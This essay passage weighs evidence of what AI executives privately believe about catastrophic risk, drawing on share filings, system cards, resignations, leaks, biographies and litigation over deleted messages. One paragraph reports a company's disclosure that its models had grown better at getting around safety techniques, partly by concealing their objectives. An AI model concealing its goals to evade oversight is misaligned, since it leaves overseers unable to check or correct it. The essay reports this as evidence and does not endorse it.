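The wording also doesn't show whose belief it is. According to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, Anthropic attributes the warning in its filing to researchers and policymakers. Nolan quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that the concern exists even "within our organization", which would be true if a few engineers were worried and the chief executive was not.

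The more technical passages are better evidence. Anthropic wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result". Lawyers copying other companies' warnings would not have written that, so it very probably came from Anthropic's own researchers. It shows that people there saw a specific problem, but not how likely they thought it was to end in disaster.

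The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the filing played down the danger and understood it to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. But on the day of the listing, Amodei said "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems", taking as long as necessary, and would not bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If thezvi read the filing correctly, Anthropic promised the public more than it was willing to put in a document that shareholders could use against it. The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the vote, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Because new shareholders can't outvote them, the pledge was easy to make and should also be easier to keep.

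OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026, so the public cannot read its list of risks. According to *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026), Altman ruled out a listing that year because of safety concerns and called even a 10 per cent risk of human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable", though he was not giving that figure as his own estimate. Delaying a share sale worth billions may not show that he was worried, because share prices had been falling and other companies had also postponed their offerings. SpaceX listed in June 2026, so its prospectus is public, but its list of risks is weak evidence of Musk's beliefs for the same reasons.

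### Companies' ratings of their own models

AI companies also publish system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and dangers. Some rate the model against thresholds the company wrote itself. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards meant for models that could substantially help someone with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic said it had not established that the model was that dangerous but could no longer rule it out.

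A rating like this is fairly good evidence that people at the company took the danger seriously, because stricter safeguards cost money and annoy some customers. The rating also has some value as publicity, since a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one. A low rating is weaker evidence that they were unworried, because it lets the company release the model with less trouble. Anthropic's share filing described these decisions as judgement calls and said the company could not guarantee that it would identify every capability it ought to restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

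Neither kind of rating shows how likely a chief executive thinks a catastrophe is. A rating covers one model and one kind of harm. The staff who run the tests may disagree with the executive who approves the release, and the published card seldom shows who argued for what. Drafts of the card would be much more informative, especially if someone had lowered a rating shortly before a launch.

### Staff, leaks and biographies

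In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". A colleague then put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10 per cent, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). The State of AI identifies the colleague as Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, or making AI reliably do what its makers intend. It quotes him as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for AI far beyond human abilities.

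Hubinger's statement is the better evidence because he still worked at the company and was speaking against its interest weeks before it sold shares. But his "we" could mean the company, his team or the people he talks to. He is a witness to Amodei's beliefs, as William Farone was to those of Philip Morris executives, only if he had discussed the subject with Amodei. His 10 per cent estimate also covered the next decade, so it isn't directly comparable with Amodei's figures, which had no deadline.

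Leaked messages are closer to private, though a chief executive who writes to hundreds of staff knows that one of them may pass the message on. In July 2025 Wired published a message in which Amodei told employees that Anthropic would seek money from Gulf states. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and that he wasn't happy about it. The message is good evidence that he would accept a moral compromise to stay competitive, but it contains no estimate of how dangerous AI is.

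Biographers depend on their subject or on the people around the subject. Altman wrote in 2025 that he and OpenAI had taken part in two books then coming out, by Keach Hagey and Ashlee Vance. Karen Hao wrote *Empire of AI* (2025) without OpenAI's cooperation, relying heavily on current and former staff. She reported that in 2023 Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues they would build a bunker before releasing AGI, and that entering it would be optional. A subject who cooperates can steer the biographer towards flattering stories, while former colleagues tend to remember the strangest remarks. Sutskever may have been serious, but "optional" sounds like a joke, and nobody has published a recording that would convey his tone.

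### Are the warnings sincere?

Many readers take Amodei at his word. In January 2026 he published a long essay on AI's dangers. A review by saanyaojha, *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejected the idea that he was protecting his market position and described him as feeling obliged to say what he thought was coming. Amodei was already working on AI's risks in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, which gives this reading some support. But the paper he co-wrote that year was about practical accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking things over, so it doesn't show that he feared extinction then.

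Others think the warnings are good for business. Quartz described the January essay as partly a "positioning statement". When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A company in the lead has the most to gain from rules that keep every company in its current position. Karpf was willing to grant that the concern was genuine, but he thought that a man with so much at stake should not decide how fast the industry goes.

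The warnings also put Anthropic at some risk. According to Newsbeast, which cites Politico, the company listed its executives' public positions among the risks to investors, because they could lead to investigations, lost government contracts and trouble over employees' visas. This weakens the theory that the warnings are pure marketing. Anthropic's best-known fight with the government is less relevant, because it began when the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which is a separate concern from losing control of AI.

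A third group suspects that the leaders are more afraid than they admit. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review of the January essay, thezvi complains that Amodei warns of a catastrophe and then criticises people who say so too plainly. Amodei had dismissed some of them as "quasi-religious". Hubinger's admission that there was no plan makes this suspicion more plausible, because Amodei was still writing in November that he believed safe AI was possible and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The two statements are compatible, though, since someone can think a problem solvable before knowing how to solve it.

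These readings overlap, because a person can be afraid and also notice that saying so attracts recruits. Evidence can separate them only if they predict different things:

| Evidence | If the public warnings match his belief | If they exaggerate it | If they understate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds he gives close colleagues | About the same as in public | Lower | Higher |
| Comments on drafts of an essay | Mostly about accuracy | Mostly about rivals, customers or regulators | Requests to sound calmer |
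| A costly safety decision nobody outside hears about | He usually accepts the cost | He usually avoids it | He accepts it and gives a milder reason |

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had often given up revenue, or much of its lead over rivals, to serve its mission. A decision to delay a model is much stronger evidence of what leaders believed about risk if the company's papers show that the model was ready to sell and was held back for safety. Without those papers, an outsider can't tell whether the reason was safety, a shortage of computer chips or a model that didn't work well enough.

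### Messages that disappear

In March 2023 Judge James Donato, hearing Epic Games's lawsuit over Google's app store, found that Google had failed to preserve its employees' chats. The system deleted one-to-one chats after 24 hours unless someone changed the setting, and Google had left employees to decide what to keep. Donato allowed the jury to infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google, whereas Judge Kessler had refused to draw such an inference about Philip Morris's deleted emails. The jury found against Google that December.

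In August 2024 another judge, Amit Mehta, declined to punish Google for lost chats in the government's case over its search engine, though he criticised how far the company went to avoid creating a paper trail. Neither case was about AI, but Google owns DeepMind, and a historian who finds no chats from before 2023 in which DeepMind's leaders express worry will need to know whether their chats from that period survived.

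Companies can also keep messages but withhold them. Government lawyers accused Google of teaching staff to copy a lawyer into sensitive emails and mark them as privileged. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema wrote that Google's misuse of privilege might well deserve punishment, though she imposed none. Advice on whether a model is safe enough to release has legal consequences, so lawyers are probably involved in the discussions historians would most want to read.

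American companies generally have to preserve relevant documents once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Before that, executives may legally set their messages to disappear on apps such as Signal. Someone who expects to end up in court may also phone instead of typing. AI leaders have now seen Brockman's diary read to a jury, so if they stop confiding in diaries, the reason may have nothing to do with how worried they are. Members of the Federal Reserve's committee likewise voiced less dissent once they knew transcripts would be published.

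Exit agreements have kept some former employees from speaking. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to take back shares. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them. Silence from people who left before then is therefore poor evidence that they had no concerns. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, had refused to sign although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. His refusal makes his warnings about AI unusually credible evidence of what he believed, though they are only indirect evidence of what Altman believed.

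### Who could force the files open

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer and competition law, was investigating several AI companies by September 2026, and Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Neither appears to have released any internal company papers yet. The commission can demand documents but usually has to keep them confidential unless it sues. In 2023 the Washington Post published the commission's 20-page list of questions to OpenAI, without OpenAI's answers. A Senate committee can issue subpoenas and publish what it gets, as a House committee did with the tobacco companies' papers, but one senator's letter doesn't oblige a company to hand over anything.

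Lawsuits may produce more evidence. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight states did in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. These suits are largely about ChatGPT's effects on users, including children, so the lawyers will probably search for messages about self-harm before messages about extinction. But Florida has also asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the states want to stop it from building self-improving AI unless it can show that the models share human values. Those requests give lawyers a reason to look for what OpenAI's leaders said about losing control of AI.

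The nonprofits' case is the most likely to reveal what leaders privately believe, if the court lets it go ahead, because the plaintiffs claim that the companies know they can't control their systems. Unlike the tobacco executives, the AI leaders have already publicly warned of the danger, so their companies might argue that the warnings were speculation or exaggeration. The companies would then have a reason to produce private messages in which executives sounded calm, and historians would have to ask whether the lawyers had left out messages in which they sounded frightened.
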